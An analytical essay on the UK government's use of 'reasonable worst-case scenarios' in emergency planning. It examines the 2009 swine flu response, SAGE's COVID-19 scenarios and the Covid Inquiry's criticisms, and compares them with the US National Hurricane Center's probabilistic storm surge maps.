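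Dame Deirdre Hine's official review of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine, 2010), recommended that ministers take responsibility for deciding how many deaths the country should plan for. The plan in force at the time had a worst case of 750,000 additional deaths. Hine declined to suggest a better figure and left ministers to consider whether to pay for the capacity to cope with that many deaths.

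### Two reasons for using a worst case

In 2010, SAGE gave the main reason for planning around a reasonable worst-case scenario. Most pandemics should be milder, so planners who are ready for the worst that might realistically happen have "a high probability of meeting the demands posed by the hazard". Birch distinguishes this from a second possible reason, that the worst outcomes deserve extra weight in decisions made under uncertainty. He thinks SAGE was traditionally interested in the scenario for the first reason, and that the second also played at least an implicit part in its advice on COVID-19.

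Planning for a severe scenario covers milder ones when they need less of the same thing. A mortuary with room for the worst case has room for anything smaller. Such planning works less well when a milder event needs something different, as swine flu partly did. According to Hine, scientists had done much of their modelling with a severe bird flu in mind. The 2009 virus was so mild that many infected people had no symptoms and never appeared in the data, and many others were already immune to similar viruses. Without a reliable count of infections, the modellers found it extremely difficult to work out what share of people fell ill and what share of those died.

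Vaccine purchases showed the same weakness. The government had arranged to buy up to 132 million doses, enough for two per person, and then found that one each was sufficient. One supplier had agreed to a break clause and the other had refused. Hine strongly supported buying vaccine in advance but wanted contracts with more flexible quantities. She also asked for vaccination advice that covered less severe viruses as well as severe ones.

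Bradley and Roussos object more broadly in *Following the Science* that a focus on reasonable worst cases throws away information decision-makers need and gives them no coherent basis for policy. Their argument about lost information is the stronger one. To choose between a cheap measure that suffices for a mild pandemic and an expensive one needed only in a severe pandemic, a decision-maker has to know how likely each kind of pandemic is, and a single scenario doesn't provide that.

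The government's second reason is to make risks comparable. The internal guide asks for an RWCS for every risk so that officials don't compare the best case for one with the worst case for another. This improves on letting each department pick its own basis, but the comparison is fair only if "reasonable" means about the same thing everywhere. As the council's storms show, two honest authors could interpret it very differently.

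| Damage in the scenario | Chance of at least that much in one of the next five years | Likelihood score |
|---|---|---|
| £500,000 | 24% | 4 |
| £1 million | 5.2% | 4 |
| £2 million | 0.7% | 2 |
| £3 million | 0.17% | 1 |

Two council officers could assess the same storms and choose different reasonable worst cases, one of £500,000 and the other of £3 million. The first would place storms among the council's more likely emergencies and the second among its rarest. The second officer's higher impact score would partly offset the lower likelihood, but any comparison between storms and power cuts would still depend on what each author considered reasonable. The Cabinet Office allows extra scenarios for a risk if they would need significantly different planning, as with coastal, river and surface-water flooding. It could also use extra scenarios to show a typical event beside a severe one.

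### Swine flu in 2009

The first two UK cases of swine flu, an H1N1 influenza virus, appeared in Scotland in late April 2009. The existing worst case of 750,000 deaths corresponds to half of a population of 60 million falling ill and 2.5% of them dying. On 29 June SAGE urgently asked its modellers for new figures, and the government released revised planning assumptions on 16 July, 3 September and 22 October. The best-known number from the first release was 65,000 deaths. Ten days earlier, the UK had recorded ten deaths. Officials reduced the planning figure significantly in the later revisions, and by 18 March 2010 the known death toll was 457.

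Both of the original plan's main assumptions were too high. Williams (2010), reporting on the Hine review, put the number of people ill at 800,000, about 1/37 of the 30 million in the plan. The 457 deaths are about 0.06% of those ill, compared with 2.5% in the plan. The true fatality rate was probably even lower, because many mild infections were not counted.

This does not prove that 65,000 was a bad worst case, since outcomes should usually be milder than a worst case. Supervisors can test a bank's risk estimates by counting its exceptions every year, but pandemics arrive decades apart, too rarely for a similar check. Even if they came every year, a figure without a stated probability could not be tested this way.

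Hine found that people took the reasonable worst case of 65,000 deaths for a government prediction. This happened even though England's Chief Medical Officer took great care in his briefings to say that the numbers were for planning, and a number of journalists reported them responsibly. Her interviewees generally agreed that the term "reasonable worst case" was unhelpful, because "reasonable" suggests an event that is reasonably likely.

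Some of them also objected that planners had built the scenario from a pessimistic value for every parameter, because those values are very unlikely to all occur together. Planners knew about the problem. A government briefing on pandemic flu, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published, listed the high-end shares of people falling ill, needing hospital care and dying, then warned that combining them "can be misleading".

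The margins multiply, as they do for pollution risks. If the share of people who fall ill and the share of those who die are independent lognormal factors with equal spreads, combining their 95th percentiles gives a death toll with only a 1% chance of being exceeded. The two factors may not be independent, since a virus that spreads easily might also tend to be mild or severe. Another briefing released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry noted no known link between transmissibility and severity, and concluded that a new virus could be high in both, so pandemics significantly worse than the RWCS were possible. The two briefings are compatible, because independence makes such a virus unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

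Hine reported that once the first wave had supplied enough data, the modellers' forecasts of the second wave were very accurate. The government never used these central estimates publicly and published only the cautious figure, because attention was still on the planning assumptions. Hine recommended that SAGE release its forecasts at regular intervals, which would make any single planning figure less newsworthy.

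She also said that early in an emergency, ministers can either assume the worst and pay for it, or act on the most likely outcome, watch events closely and change course if necessary. Officials tend to default to the first when they have little information, and Hine wanted ministers to choose deliberately. She still judged the cautious response in 2009 proportionate and effective. It cost £1.2 billion, more than half of it spent in advance on vaccine deals, drugs and equipment.

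The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee reached a similar view on communication. Its chair, Andrew Miller, called reasonable worst cases "potentially misleading" and asked the government to make the public familiar with "most probable scenarios" (*Committee publishes report on scientific advice and evidence in emergencies*, UK Parliament, 2011). In a debate that year, an MP said that no minister could have withheld the 65,000 figure, and suggested giving the extremes but concentrating on the most likely scenarios (*Scientific Advice (Emergencies) Debate*, Parallel Parliament, 2011). The government's minister said that an expert panel was working on how to communicate risk.

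The government conceded part of the criticism in its 2011 influenza strategy. It wrote that many people had wrongly taken the planning assumptions to be the likely scenario, because "no indication was given of how unlikely it was" that the scenario would be exceeded. The strategy kept the planning figures of 50% of people falling ill and 2.5% of those dying, and again did not give the probability of exceeding them.

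### The pandemic entry in 2026

The pandemic scenario still assumes that up to half the population falls ill. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives it an impact score of 5 (catastrophic) and a likelihood of 5–25% over five years. The government says the share of people falling ill "could be higher or lower" depending on the pathogen, but gives no range. In the 2023 edition of the register, which described the scenario more fully, the Cabinet Office assumed a respiratory pandemic that nobody did anything to slow, in which 4% of people with symptoms needed hospital care and 2.5% died.

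Past pandemics give a rough check on what the 5–25% covers. There have been five since 1918: influenza in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, and COVID-19. At that rate, the chance of at least one in any five years is about 21%, well inside the band. Only the 1918 pandemic came close to a fatality rate of 2.5%, and Hine puts its rate at around 2%. One pandemic of that kind in 108 years implies a five-year chance of about 4.5%, just below the band. A single event can't distinguish 4% from 8%, so the official figure may be right whether it refers to any pandemic or only to one this severe. But the difference between 4.5% and 21% matters a lot to anyone deciding how many hospital beds to pay for, and the band contains most of that range.

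The UK Health Security Agency published its first *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)*, the 2025 edition, on 11 June 2026. It covers 22 health risks and is more specific than the register. In its influenza scenario, adapted from the 2025 register, 33.5 million people fall ill in several waves over two years. Of these, 4% (about 1.3 million) need hospital care, and a quarter of those patients need the highest level of critical care. The economic cost is £1.9 trillion. With the 2.5% fatality rate from the 2023 register, such a pandemic would kill about 840,000 people.

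UKHSA's coronavirus scenario is much milder, with 10 million confirmed infections and 100,000 deaths in the first year. It assumes that vaccination starts after about three months and that testing and other measures help to reduce transmission. By UKHSA's count, COVID-19 killed about 51,000 people in the UK in its first six months, so the scenario is close to a repeat of that pandemic with a faster vaccine. Both scenarios are labelled "reasonable worst case", but the 2023 register's influenza-like scenario assumed no response, while UKHSA's coronavirus scenario includes one. That difference, which the label doesn't show, could account for much of the gap between 840,000 and 100,000 deaths.

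The worst case also depends on how the agency divides up its risks. Its scenario for bird flu in humans describes an outbreak that causes 2,000 cases and 500 deaths in six months and is brought under control. The worst plausible outcome of such an outbreak is a pandemic, but that has a separate entry, so a reader who looked only at the bird flu page would miss it. UKHSA warns readers of this at the top of the scenario and refers them to the pandemic entry, which is good practice.

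The two documents also differ on "Disease X", the World Health Organization's name for a pandemic caused by an unidentified pathogen. The register includes it in the pandemic entry, with the same 5–25% likelihood and the same 50%. UKHSA expects such a disease would probably resemble one of its existing scenarios, but it did not consider its method appropriate for "an entirely hypothetical threat". UKHSA's position is easier to defend for severity than for likelihood. Past pandemics of every kind give some evidence of how often a new one arrives, but planners derived the 50% from influenza in the twentieth century, and an unknown pathogen need not spread like influenza.

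## What COVID-19 showed about the reasonable worst case

At the start of 2020, British officials had a reasonable worst-case scenario (RWCS) for an influenza pandemic. They wrote three more for COVID-19 between March and July, and the epidemic was worse than each of those three in at least one respect that mattered to planners.

| Scenario | Main assumptions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza, 2019 | Half the population falls ill and nobody slows the virus | 820,000 |
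| COVID-19, early March 2020 | 80% of the population catches the virus, 1% of them die and nobody slows it | 520,000 |
| COVID-19, 29 March 2020 | The lockdown continues but people comply poorly | 50,000 (30 March to September 2020) |
| COVID-19, 30 July 2020 | A second wave, with new restrictions in September and December | 85,000 (July 2020 to March 2021) |

The reasonable worst-case figure for COVID-19 fell tenfold during March, although the modellers had become more pessimistic about how fast the virus spread. The early figure was for an epidemic that nobody tried to slow, and the later one included the effect of the lockdown. Someone who saw both figures under the same label could easily have concluded that the virus was less dangerous than scientists had feared.

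### Nothing between 200 deaths and 820,000

The classified risk assessment of 2019 had two scenarios for infectious disease. In one, influenza made 32.8 million people ill and killed 820,000. In the other, a new disease made 2,000 people ill and killed 200. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first from the public inquiry into the pandemic, found that officials had modelled the smaller scenario on the 2002–03 outbreak of SARS, a severe lung disease caused by a coronavirus. Their expert advisers had called such an outbreak likely but said they could not estimate its likelihood or impact any further.

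The two scenarios also assumed different responses. For the new disease, officials assumed that contact tracing (finding and isolating people whom a patient may have infected) would contain the outbreak. For influenza, they assumed no countermeasures, because their effect would depend on the virus. As a result, the government had no scenario for a coronavirus that spread as widely as influenza.

Ministers received these figures in a confusing form, because officials paired the probability of any influenza pandemic with the death toll of an exceptionally bad one. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, officials told him that the chance of an influenza pandemic was 3% a year, because there had been three in the twentieth century. They gave its impact as 750,000 deaths, the figure from the RWCS then in force. A minister who multiplied the two would expect an average of 22,500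 deaths a year. But on the Inquiry's figures, those three pandemics killed about 228,000, 5,000 and 37,500 people in the UK, an average of about 90,000 each, or 2,700 a year at 3% a year. Britain had fewer people then, but not nearly few enough to explain the difference.

### The scenario of early March 2020

In early March 2020, the SAGE secretariat's *Current understanding of COVID-19 compared with NSRA Pandemic Influenza planning assumptions* compared the new virus with influenza in a table. Birch gives the infection and fatality rates for COVID-19.

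| | Influenza | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| People infected or ill | 50% of the population fall ill | 80% catch the virus and 50% have symptoms |
| Hospital patients | 1.3 million | 4.2 million |
| Patients in critical care (influenza) or on ventilation (COVID-19) | 328,000 | 781,000 |
| Vaccine | Likely to take at least six months | None likely during a UK epidemic |
| Deaths | 820,000 | 520,000 |

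If 80% of a population of about 66 million were infected, there would be roughly 52 million infections, and if 1% of those infected died, about 520,000 deaths. SAGE expected 95% of cases to occur within nine weeks, and almost a fifth of them in the peak week.

The COVID-19 scenario has fewer deaths than the influenza one but more than three times as many hospital patients. The influenza scenario is therefore the worst case for planning mortuaries, and the COVID-19 scenario for planning hospital beds.

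### Optimism inside a worst case

Birch takes aim at SAGE's main reason for using worst cases, that preparing for one also covers anything milder. He argues that COVID-19 exposed two exceptions. The first concerns a scenario that is pessimistic in most respects but not all:

1. If a scenario is optimistic about something important, reality may turn out worse in that respect, and a plan built on the scenario may fail.
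2. SAGE's scenario was pessimistic about how many people would catch the virus and how many of them would die. But it was optimistic about speed. SAGE assumed a basic reproduction number (R0, the average number of people whom one patient infects when nobody is immune) of 2.4, and a doubling time of four to six days. It also assumed that surveillance would reveal an epidemic 9 to 11 weeks before the peak.
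3. The reproduction number in England was almost certainly above 2.4 before the lockdown.
4. Planners therefore believed that they had more time than they did, and delayed measures that the country urgently needed.

Higher estimates of R0 were available at the time. A study in *The Lancet* put it at 2.7 on 31 January, and a group at the Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US put it between 4.7 and 6.6 on 11 February. SAGE's own draft of 6 March dropped the 2.4 figure without replacing it.

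The effect on timing was large. According to later modelling, between 20,000 and 28,000 people in England had caught the virus by 2 March, and between 1.9 and 2.3 million by 23 March, when the lockdown began. If infections had doubled every five days, 24,000 would have grown to about 440,000 over those three weeks. The estimated total was nearly five times as high, which implies a doubling time of about 3.3 days.

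An error in R0 hardly changes the number of deaths in an unchecked epidemic. In the simplest model, raising R0 from 2.4 to 2.8 increases the share of people who eventually catch the virus only from 88% to 93%. Anyone who judged the scenario by its 520,000 projected deaths would have found it extremely pessimistic and had no reason to check whether any of its assumptions were optimistic.

### When the worst case favours the wrong strategy

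Birch's second exception would apply even to a scenario that was pessimistic in every respect. It depends on what SAGE assumed about the future:

1. In the worst case, no vaccine or effective treatment arrives, contact tracing never works, and people do not change their habits for good. SAGE also assumed that restrictions could last only 13 to 17 weeks.
2. On those assumptions, suppressing the virus in spring leaves most people without immunity. The epidemic returns at full strength in the autumn, just before hospitals are busiest.
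3. The best plan for the worst case is therefore a moderate one, which slows the epidemic but lets it pass through the population by the summer. Enough people become immune to stop the virus spreading again.
4. If even one of the pessimistic assumptions is false, strong suppression is likely to be far better, because it keeps people from catching the virus until a vaccine or working contact tracing can protect them.
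5. So the best plan for the worst case can be a bad plan for a milder one, which may need a different strategy and not just less of the same measures.

Assuming the worst about vaccines made strong action look pointless, much as assuming weak steel in a beam can endanger the column in an earthquake. Suppose, in an example with invented numbers, that the government can either slow the epidemic or suppress it, and a vaccine may or may not arrive within a year.

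| Strategy | Deaths if no vaccine arrives | Deaths if a vaccine arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the epidemic | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| Suppress it | 400,000 | 100,000 |

A government that plans only for the worst case looks at the first column and slows the epidemic rather than suppressing it. Suppression has the lower expected death toll if the chance of a vaccine is above 50%, but a government given only the RWCS can't tell that its choice depends on that chance.

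According to Birch, SAGE favoured the moderate strategy from 5 to 16 March. Modellers at Imperial College London then published a paper on closing schools and other places repeatedly, for about two thirds of the time, until a vaccine became available. SAGE's modelling subgroup backed suppression on 16 March, and two days later SAGE advised closing schools nationwide.

Birch shows convincingly that the moderate strategy made sense only on pessimistic assumptions, but it is less clear that the RWCS convention was to blame. He acknowledges that the limit of 13 to 17 weeks and the doubts about public compliance were background assumptions, not formally part of the RWCS. SAGE could have made the same assumptions while working from a central estimate. Birch himself argues that the strategy changed because advisers began to consider an option they had previously thought too radical.

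The UK Covid-19 Inquiry also blames a lack of urgency. In her statement on its *Module 2 Report*, the chair, Baroness Hallett, says that all four UK governments knew of the scenario in which up to 80% of people caught the virus, and still failed to act quickly enough. She calls February 2020 "a lost month". This is compatible with Birch's account, since ministers may be slow to act on even a severe scenario if they believe the peak is months away.

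### Objections to Birch's argument

The most obvious objection to Birch's argument is that SAGE was right about the second wave. The official death toll rose from 41,650 on 1 September 2020 to 124,288 on 1 March 2021. Birch replies that even this wave fell far short of producing herd immunity, since another began in the summer of 2021 despite mass vaccination. The original strategy required herd immunity without vaccines, which would have taken a much larger epidemic. That claim can't be tested directly, but the summer wave is good evidence for his view.

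Others might say that an emergency leaves no time to study many scenarios, and that looking at hopeful ones encourages complacency. Birch accepts that SAGE could not have put precise probabilities on the scenarios, but argues that it could still have looked for policies that worked acceptably under a wide range of assumptions. The invented example supports his argument, because even without a probability, ministers could have seen from a two-column table that the wrong choice in either direction could lead to 150,000 more deaths.

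Birch discusses a problem with looking for such "robust" policies. Suppression failed in a wide range of SAGE's models because none of them included a vaccine. But if modellers add possible game-changers such as vaccines, they have no principled reason to leave out bad ones, such as a deadlier variant that makes a government regret not having built up immunity. No policy is acceptable in every case. Birch concludes that somebody has to choose which surprises to guard against, and that advisers should tell ministers which ones they have set aside and in what circumstances ministers would seriously regret following the advice.

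One possible remedy is to make the worst case pessimistic about everything. Birch recommends such a "globally pessimistic scenario" for showing how bad things could become and for particular decisions, such as how much protective equipment to order, but he does not want it to dominate planning. Planners relying on it would have to assume, for example, that hardly anyone obeys restrictions, and would then reject restrictions that might work well. The scenario could also be extremely unlikely, for the same reason that multiplying several 95th percentiles gives an extreme result.

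### The scenarios of 29 March and 30 July

Six days after the lockdown began, the SAGE secretariat's *Reasonable Worst-Case Planning Scenario* (2020) raised R0 to 2.8 and shortened the doubling time to 3.3 days. It also gave planners two scenarios, both assuming that the restrictions would stay in place for six months.

| | Poor compliance (the RWCS) | Good compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in workplace contacts | 25% | 50% |
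| Fall in other contacts outside the home | 66% | 90% |
| Households that quarantine when a member is ill | 50% | 75% |
| Reproduction number under restrictions | Just below 1 | About 0.6 |
| Deaths | 50,000 | About 6,000 (sum of the weekly figures) |

The totals differ so much because each infection can cause others. If each patient infects 0.6 others on average, one patient leads to an average of 1.5 further infections before the chain dies out. At 0.95, the average is 19. A small error in estimating how well people comply can therefore cause a large error in the projected number of deaths.

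Officials called the second scenario "optimistic" and included it only for context. Planners therefore had a pessimistic figure and an optimistic one but no central estimate, and they could not tell which of the two was closer to what the modellers expected.

Total deaths in the first wave came close to the reasonable worst case. The official toll of 41,650 by 1 September counts only people who died within 28 days of a positive test, while UKHSA's broader count is about 51,000 in the first six months. The peak, however, was much higher than the worst case. SAGE's secretariat put the worst-case peak at 2,700 deaths a week, but the official count soon averaged more than 900 a day, or over 6,300 a week. Because deaths follow infections by several weeks, the modellers had probably underestimated how many people had already caught the virus. A hospital that planned for the reasonable worst case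 would have expected a long plateau rather than the sharp peak that occurred.

That summer, the government at first considered more than one future. The COVID-19 Taskforce's *COVID-19 Winter Preparedness* (2020), dated 2 July, proposed planning scenarios that included a benign winter with low infection rates throughout, as well as one in which the virus came back strongly. By 30 July officials had settled on a single RWCS. It appears in *Reasonable worst-case planning scenario* (2020), by the secretariat of SPI-M, SAGE's modelling group, and describes the following course:

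- Infections double by the end of August, and double again in the first two weeks of September.
- New measures then hold the reproduction number at about 1 until the end of October.
- Infections quadruple in November.
- Further measures halve contacts between households, compared with normal life, until the end of March 2021. Schools stay open.

The modellers estimated that 85,000 people would die between 1 July 2020 and 31 March 2021, with deaths peaking at about 800 a day in late February. They also estimated that 356,000 people would need hospital treatment.

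The actual winter was worse than the scenario. Deaths in the scenario's weekly table add up to about 62,000 from 2 September to 2 March. The official toll rose by 82,638 between 1 September and 1 March, a third more. That rise nearly matched the scenario's nine-month total with a month still to go, although the scenario placed about 21,000 of its deaths in March. Deaths also peaked earlier and higher than in the scenario, at more than 1,200 a day in January. The two counts use slightly different definitions, but the gap is too large for that to explain much of it.

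A cautious figure can be well chosen and still be exceeded once. The July figure had no stated probability, so nobody can say whether its failure was a rare event. Bad luck did contribute, because the Alpha variant appeared in the autumn and spread faster than earlier forms of the virus.

The rest was foreseeable, because the scenario depended on the government taking effective measures in mid-September. On 21 September SAGE gave ministers a shortlist of five measures, including a short lockdown and the closure of all bars and restaurants. The government adopted one of them, advice to work from home, along with some weaker measures of its own. Infections kept rising through October. The 85,000 figure was therefore based on a condition that had failed five months before the period ended, and a warning attached to the figure could have prompted officials to replace it.

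Birch finds it remarkable that a worst case included such an assumption. SAGE had written the first scenario itself, but advisers agreed the July one with the Cabinet Office and, according to the modelling group, with ministers. Birch thinks ministers can reasonably tell modellers which restrictions they are willing to impose, but not how well unspecified restrictions will work. His objection is persuasive, because a worst case that assumes the government will succeed leaves out one of the main things that could go wrong.

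According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, none of the four governments paid enough attention to a possible second wave, and they had very little contingency planning. Yet the UK government had a detailed scenario for such a wave, so writing a worst case evidently did not ensure that anyone prepared for it.

### The press conference of 31 October 2020

The July scenario was confidential until *The Spectator*, a British magazine, published a leaked copy on 29 October. Two days later the prime minister, Boris Johnson, announced a second national lockdown for England. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, presented charts to explain why.

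Some of the charts looked about six weeks ahead and gave ranges for hospital admissions and deaths. Another showed long-range scenarios from several modelling groups, which assumed that the government would take no further action. In the most severe scenario, from Public Health England and the University of Cambridge, deaths reached about 4,000 a day in December. That figure, roughly four times the spring peak, dominated the news coverage.

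That scenario was about three weeks old. Researchers at Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine pointed out that it implied about 1,000 deaths a day at the start of November, when the country was recording fewer than 300. The Cambridge group had since produced lower forecasts. Officials also corrected one of the shorter-range charts, cutting the upper end of its range for daily deaths in early December from about 1,500 to about 1,000.

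On 3 November Vallance told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that the 4,000 figure came from work towards a new reasonable worst case. He said he had presented it as a scenario from a couple of weeks earlier and regretted it if that had not come across. On 5 November the UK Statistics Authority, the independent body that oversees official statistics, said the government had not consistently supported its use of data with transparent and timely information. It warned that this could confuse the public and undermine confidence in the figures. It wanted the government to publish a model's results, methods and main assumptions at the same time as anyone referred to the model in public.

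The case for a lockdown did not depend on the figure of 4,000 deaths a day. Infections were already rising quickly, and deaths in January passed 1,200 a day even after a lockdown. But the chart let critics attack the weakest number, and the later figures could not settle the argument because nobody could observe what would have happened without a lockdown.

### Faults of the convention and faults of presentation

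Better presentation would have prevented most of the trouble in October. The officials could have left out the old scenario, or printed its date and assumptions on the chart, and shown a central estimate more prominently than the extreme line. Following the Statistics Authority's standard would have let outsiders check the numbers that evening. The public would have known what each scenario assumed, though they would still have had no probability for any of them.

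The people using the scenario in early March were SAGE's own members, who knew it was not a forecast, so unclear presentation can't explain what happened. Their difficulty was that a single set of assumptions hid how much the choice of strategy depended on a vaccine, and a pessimistic total distracted them from an optimistic growth rate. These faults come from the convention, or at least from the habit of planning around one scenario at a time.

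The July scenario was well presented in several respects. It stated the period, the quantities and many of the assumptions. It also stated that it was a scenario and "not a prediction", and that several other worst cases were possible. It advised planners to be "conscious of the limitations of relying on a single scenario", but provided only one.

The government has since only partly dealt with the problem of presentation. In its March 2026 response to the Inquiry's second report, the UK Government (2026) said it would try to publish SAGE's papers as soon as practicable in an emergency. But the guidance provides for publication only "as and when appropriate", and ministers would decide whether sharing advice might do harm. That is weaker than the Statistics Authority's request for publication whenever someone used a model in public.

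### What the Inquiry found

Hallett's 2024 report lists five major flaws in how the UK assessed risk, and the first is reliance on a single scenario. The government had treated pandemic influenza as representative of all pandemics, which implied that nobody needed to prepare separately for another disease on the same scale. Hallett concluded that a large coronavirus outbreak was foreseeable, because SARS and MERS had already shown that coronaviruses could cause dangerous outbreaks. She therefore disagreed with the several witnesses and departments that called COVID-19 a "black swan", an event nobody could have foreseen. She called the absence of such an outbreak from the assessments a "fundamental error".

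The second flaw was that officials planned for the consequences of a pandemic and hardly considered stopping one. John Edmunds, a modeller who served on SAGE, attributed this to the influenza scenario being largely unmitigated. Hancock called it a failure of "doctrine". Whitty only half agreed, because he thought the country also needed a practical plan for when everything else had failed. An unmitigated scenario is good for that purpose but a poor guide to the costs of trying to stop the disease, which turned out to be enormous. A government board noted in 2022 that the economy had shrunk by 25% between February and April 2020, partly because of the lockdown, and that the risk assessment still did not fully cover such measures.

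The remaining flaws concern emergencies that set off other emergencies, long-term weaknesses such as poor public health, and the weak connection between assessing a risk and building the means to deal with it.

Much of the expert evidence supported using a set of scenarios. The Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the national risk assessment for the government in 2021, recommended a range of scenarios for each risk to explore uncertainty and find extra planning needs. Vallance, Whitty, Edmunds and Mark Walport, a former chief scientific adviser, all told the Inquiry they agreed. Hallett also endorsed Hine's earlier worry that people mistake a reasonable worst case for a prediction. She wanted scenarios "up to and beyond the reasonable worst case".

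Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergencies secretariat from 2016 to 2020, argued against using many pandemic scenarios on practical grounds. She said it would have taken more staff than she had, that no government can plan for everything, and that the sensible approach is to build general capabilities and adapt them quickly when something happens.

Her objection has some force if every scenario needs full impact scores and a review by outside experts. Officials could avoid much of that work by scoring one scenario in full and giving only a few numbers, such as deaths and hospital patients, for two or three others. Preparing a set of scenarios would also have taken little work compared with the harm from the mistake it might have prevented. One extra scenario, for a coronavirus that spread like influenza, would have filled the gap between 200 and 820,000 deaths.

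In her third recommendation, Hallett asks the four governments to move away from single reasonable worst-case scenarios towards a wider range for each risk. She also wants them to give less weight to likelihood, because the country should prepare for unlikely disasters too and because likelihood is hard to estimate. That makes sense when officials decide which disasters to consider, but it is harder to justify when ministers decide how to spend money. A minister who can afford only one of two precautions against equally harmful events needs to know whether one event is a hundred times more likely than the other. A range of scenarios without even rough probabilities would give ministers little help in deciding how much to spend on each.

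### The government's response and the 2026 register

In January 2025 the UK Government (2025) accepted that planning should not rest on a single scenario "in isolation", but kept the reasonable worst-case scenario as its benchmark for building general emergency capabilities.

| What the Inquiry asked for | What the government said |
|---|---|
| A wider range of scenarios for each risk | Departments must already produce several, and future editions will show the variations more prominently |
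| More attention to prevention | Future editions will state the assumptions behind each assessment more clearly |
| Analysis of combined emergencies | It has analysed linked risks since 2023 and is building a digital tool to display them |
| Assessment of long-term risks | A separate assessment covers problems such as climate change and antibiotic resistance |
| Effects on vulnerable people | Departments received new guidance in October 2024 |
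| A link to the country's real capabilities | By 2026 it will pilot a method based on preparedness instead of likelihood |

The 2026 register includes 8 linked scenarios in response to the request to cover combined emergencies. These can only be examples, since the register's 87 standalone risks make 3,741 possible pairs, but planners may be able to use only a few well-chosen examples anyway.

Linked scenarios do not answer the request for a range within each risk, because they combine different emergencies and do not show milder or more severe versions of one. The pandemic entry still gives no range for the share of people who fall ill, and describes no typical pandemic beside the worst one. The UK Health Security Agency has done better, with separate scenarios for influenza and a coronavirus. The government says departments must write several versions of each risk for the classified assessment,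 but the public can't check whether they have.

So the 2026 register only partly meets the recommendation, and it falls short on the most important point. Keeping the RWCS as a benchmark is reasonable for capabilities that work in any emergency, such as hospital beds. It does not help with the choice SAGE faced in March 2020, where the milder cases called for a different strategy.

The Inquiry has published much of the information a fuller pandemic entry would need. Its table of past outbreaks includes six respiratory pandemics since 1918. Officials who counted three in the twentieth century left out the influenza of 1977–78. The six killed about 457, 5,000, 6,000, 37,500, 226,000 and 228,000 people in the UK, with a median of about 22,000. Six events are too few to support a precise forecast, and medicine, population size and the government's response differed each time. But officials could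 have printed the six death tolls beside the worst case, which would have shown readers that the scenario is far more severe than any of those pandemics.

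## Storm forecasts and how people read a worst-case number

The US government's National Hurricane Center also publishes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", but it attaches a probability, which the British version lacks. When a hurricane approaches the Atlantic or Gulf coast, the center maps how deep the sea could flood land that is normally dry. At each place, the water has about a 1-in-10 chance of rising higher than the map shows. Psychologists have also run experiments on how the public reads worst-case weather figures, which provide some direct evidence on whether such figures distort people's expectations.

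### The storm surge map

A storm surge is seawater that a storm pushes ashore on top of the normal tide. It accounts for 49% of deaths from Atlantic tropical cyclones, according to *A National View of Storm Surge Risk and Inundation* (Zachry, Booth and colleagues, 2015). The National Weather Service and the *Potential Storm Surge Flooding Map* (2016) from its National Hurricane Center describe how forecasters make the map.

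1. They start from the official forecast of the hurricane's track, strength, size and speed.
2. They take the average errors in such forecasts over the past five years and create 500 to 1,000 variants of the storm that depart from the forecast by errors of that kind. Some variants come ashore further along the coast, and others are larger, stronger or slower.
3. They weight each variant by its likelihood. For forward speed, for example, they use seven values and give each a weight of one seventh.
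4. A computer model called SLOSH calculates the water level that each variant would cause at every point, given the shape of the coast, the slope of the sea bed and the tide.
5. At each point, they find the level that variants with a combined weight of 10% exceed, and subtract the height of the ground.

If there were 700 variants with equal weights, the map would show the depth that 70 of them exceeded.

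The method resembles a bank's historical simulation, with past forecast errors in place of past market movements, and it has a similar weakness. Because the spread comes from average errors, a hurricane that is unusually hard to predict probably has more than a 10% chance of exceeding the mapped depths. The map adjusts as forecasting improves. The centre's three-day forecasts missed the point of landfall by about 350 miles on average in the mid-1980s and by about 100 miles three decades later (LeClerc 2014, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*). Smaller errors bring the variants closer together, so less of the coast gets a high figure, although the level of caution is still 10%.

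The National Hurricane Center says the map leaves out waves, rain, rivers and flooding inside levees. Zachry and colleagues estimate that waves would add 10–50% to the water levels in related simulations. The chance that a street floods more deeply than the map shows, from all causes together, is therefore above 10% in some places.

UCAR, a consortium of American universities that trains forecasters, explains the choice of 10% in terms of regret. A household that prepares for the mapped depth will be well prepared nine times out of ten, without having to prepare for the most extreme storm imaginable. SAGE gave the same reasoning for its pandemic scenarios, but here the "high probability" of coping is specified as 90%. No single level suits everyone. A hospital that needs a day to move its patients might reasonably want the depth with a 1% chance of being exceeded.

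UCAR's course also shows how a forecast without the variants can mislead. Twelve hours before one hurricane came ashore, the single best forecast put surge at up to 14 feet in Mobile Bay, Alabama, and only 2 to 3 feet in Pensacola, Florida, to the east. A Pensacola resident who saw only that forecast would have prepared for minor flooding. The storm then shifted slightly eastward and grew, and Pensacola got nearly 8 to 12 feet while Mobile Bay got 2 to 4. The probabilistic forecast had put the chance of at least 8 feet at 50–60% in Pensacola and 60–70% around Mobile Bay, which gave Pensacola most of the warning it needed.

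The centre used to report surge as a height above a standard sea level, but its map now gives the depth of water above the ground. In a survey of coastal Florida, only 14% of people knew their home's elevation. Where the ground is 10 feet above sea level, a surge of 15 feet above sea level leaves 5 feet of water, but some people expected 15.

The centre uses a different cautious figure for planning before a storm exists. It simulates tens of thousands of hypothetical hurricanes and keeps the highest water level at each point for each category of storm. Zachry and colleagues call this composite a "near-worst-case scenario" and note that no single hurricane would produce it. The composite has no exceedance probability, because nobody has yet forecast a storm. Officials who need more than 48 hours to evacuate an area usually start from these composites and switch to the forecast-based products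 as the storm approaches.

### Ten per cent at each place

The 10% applies to each location separately. Suppose a hurricane is equally likely to come ashore at any one of five towns. The town it hits gets either 8 or 12 feet of water, with equal probability, and the other four get 2 feet. Each town then has a 10% chance of 12 feet, a 10% chance of 8 feet and an 80% chance of 2 feet. The depth with a 10% chance of being exceeded is 8 feet in every town, so a map made this way shows 8 feet along the whole coast.

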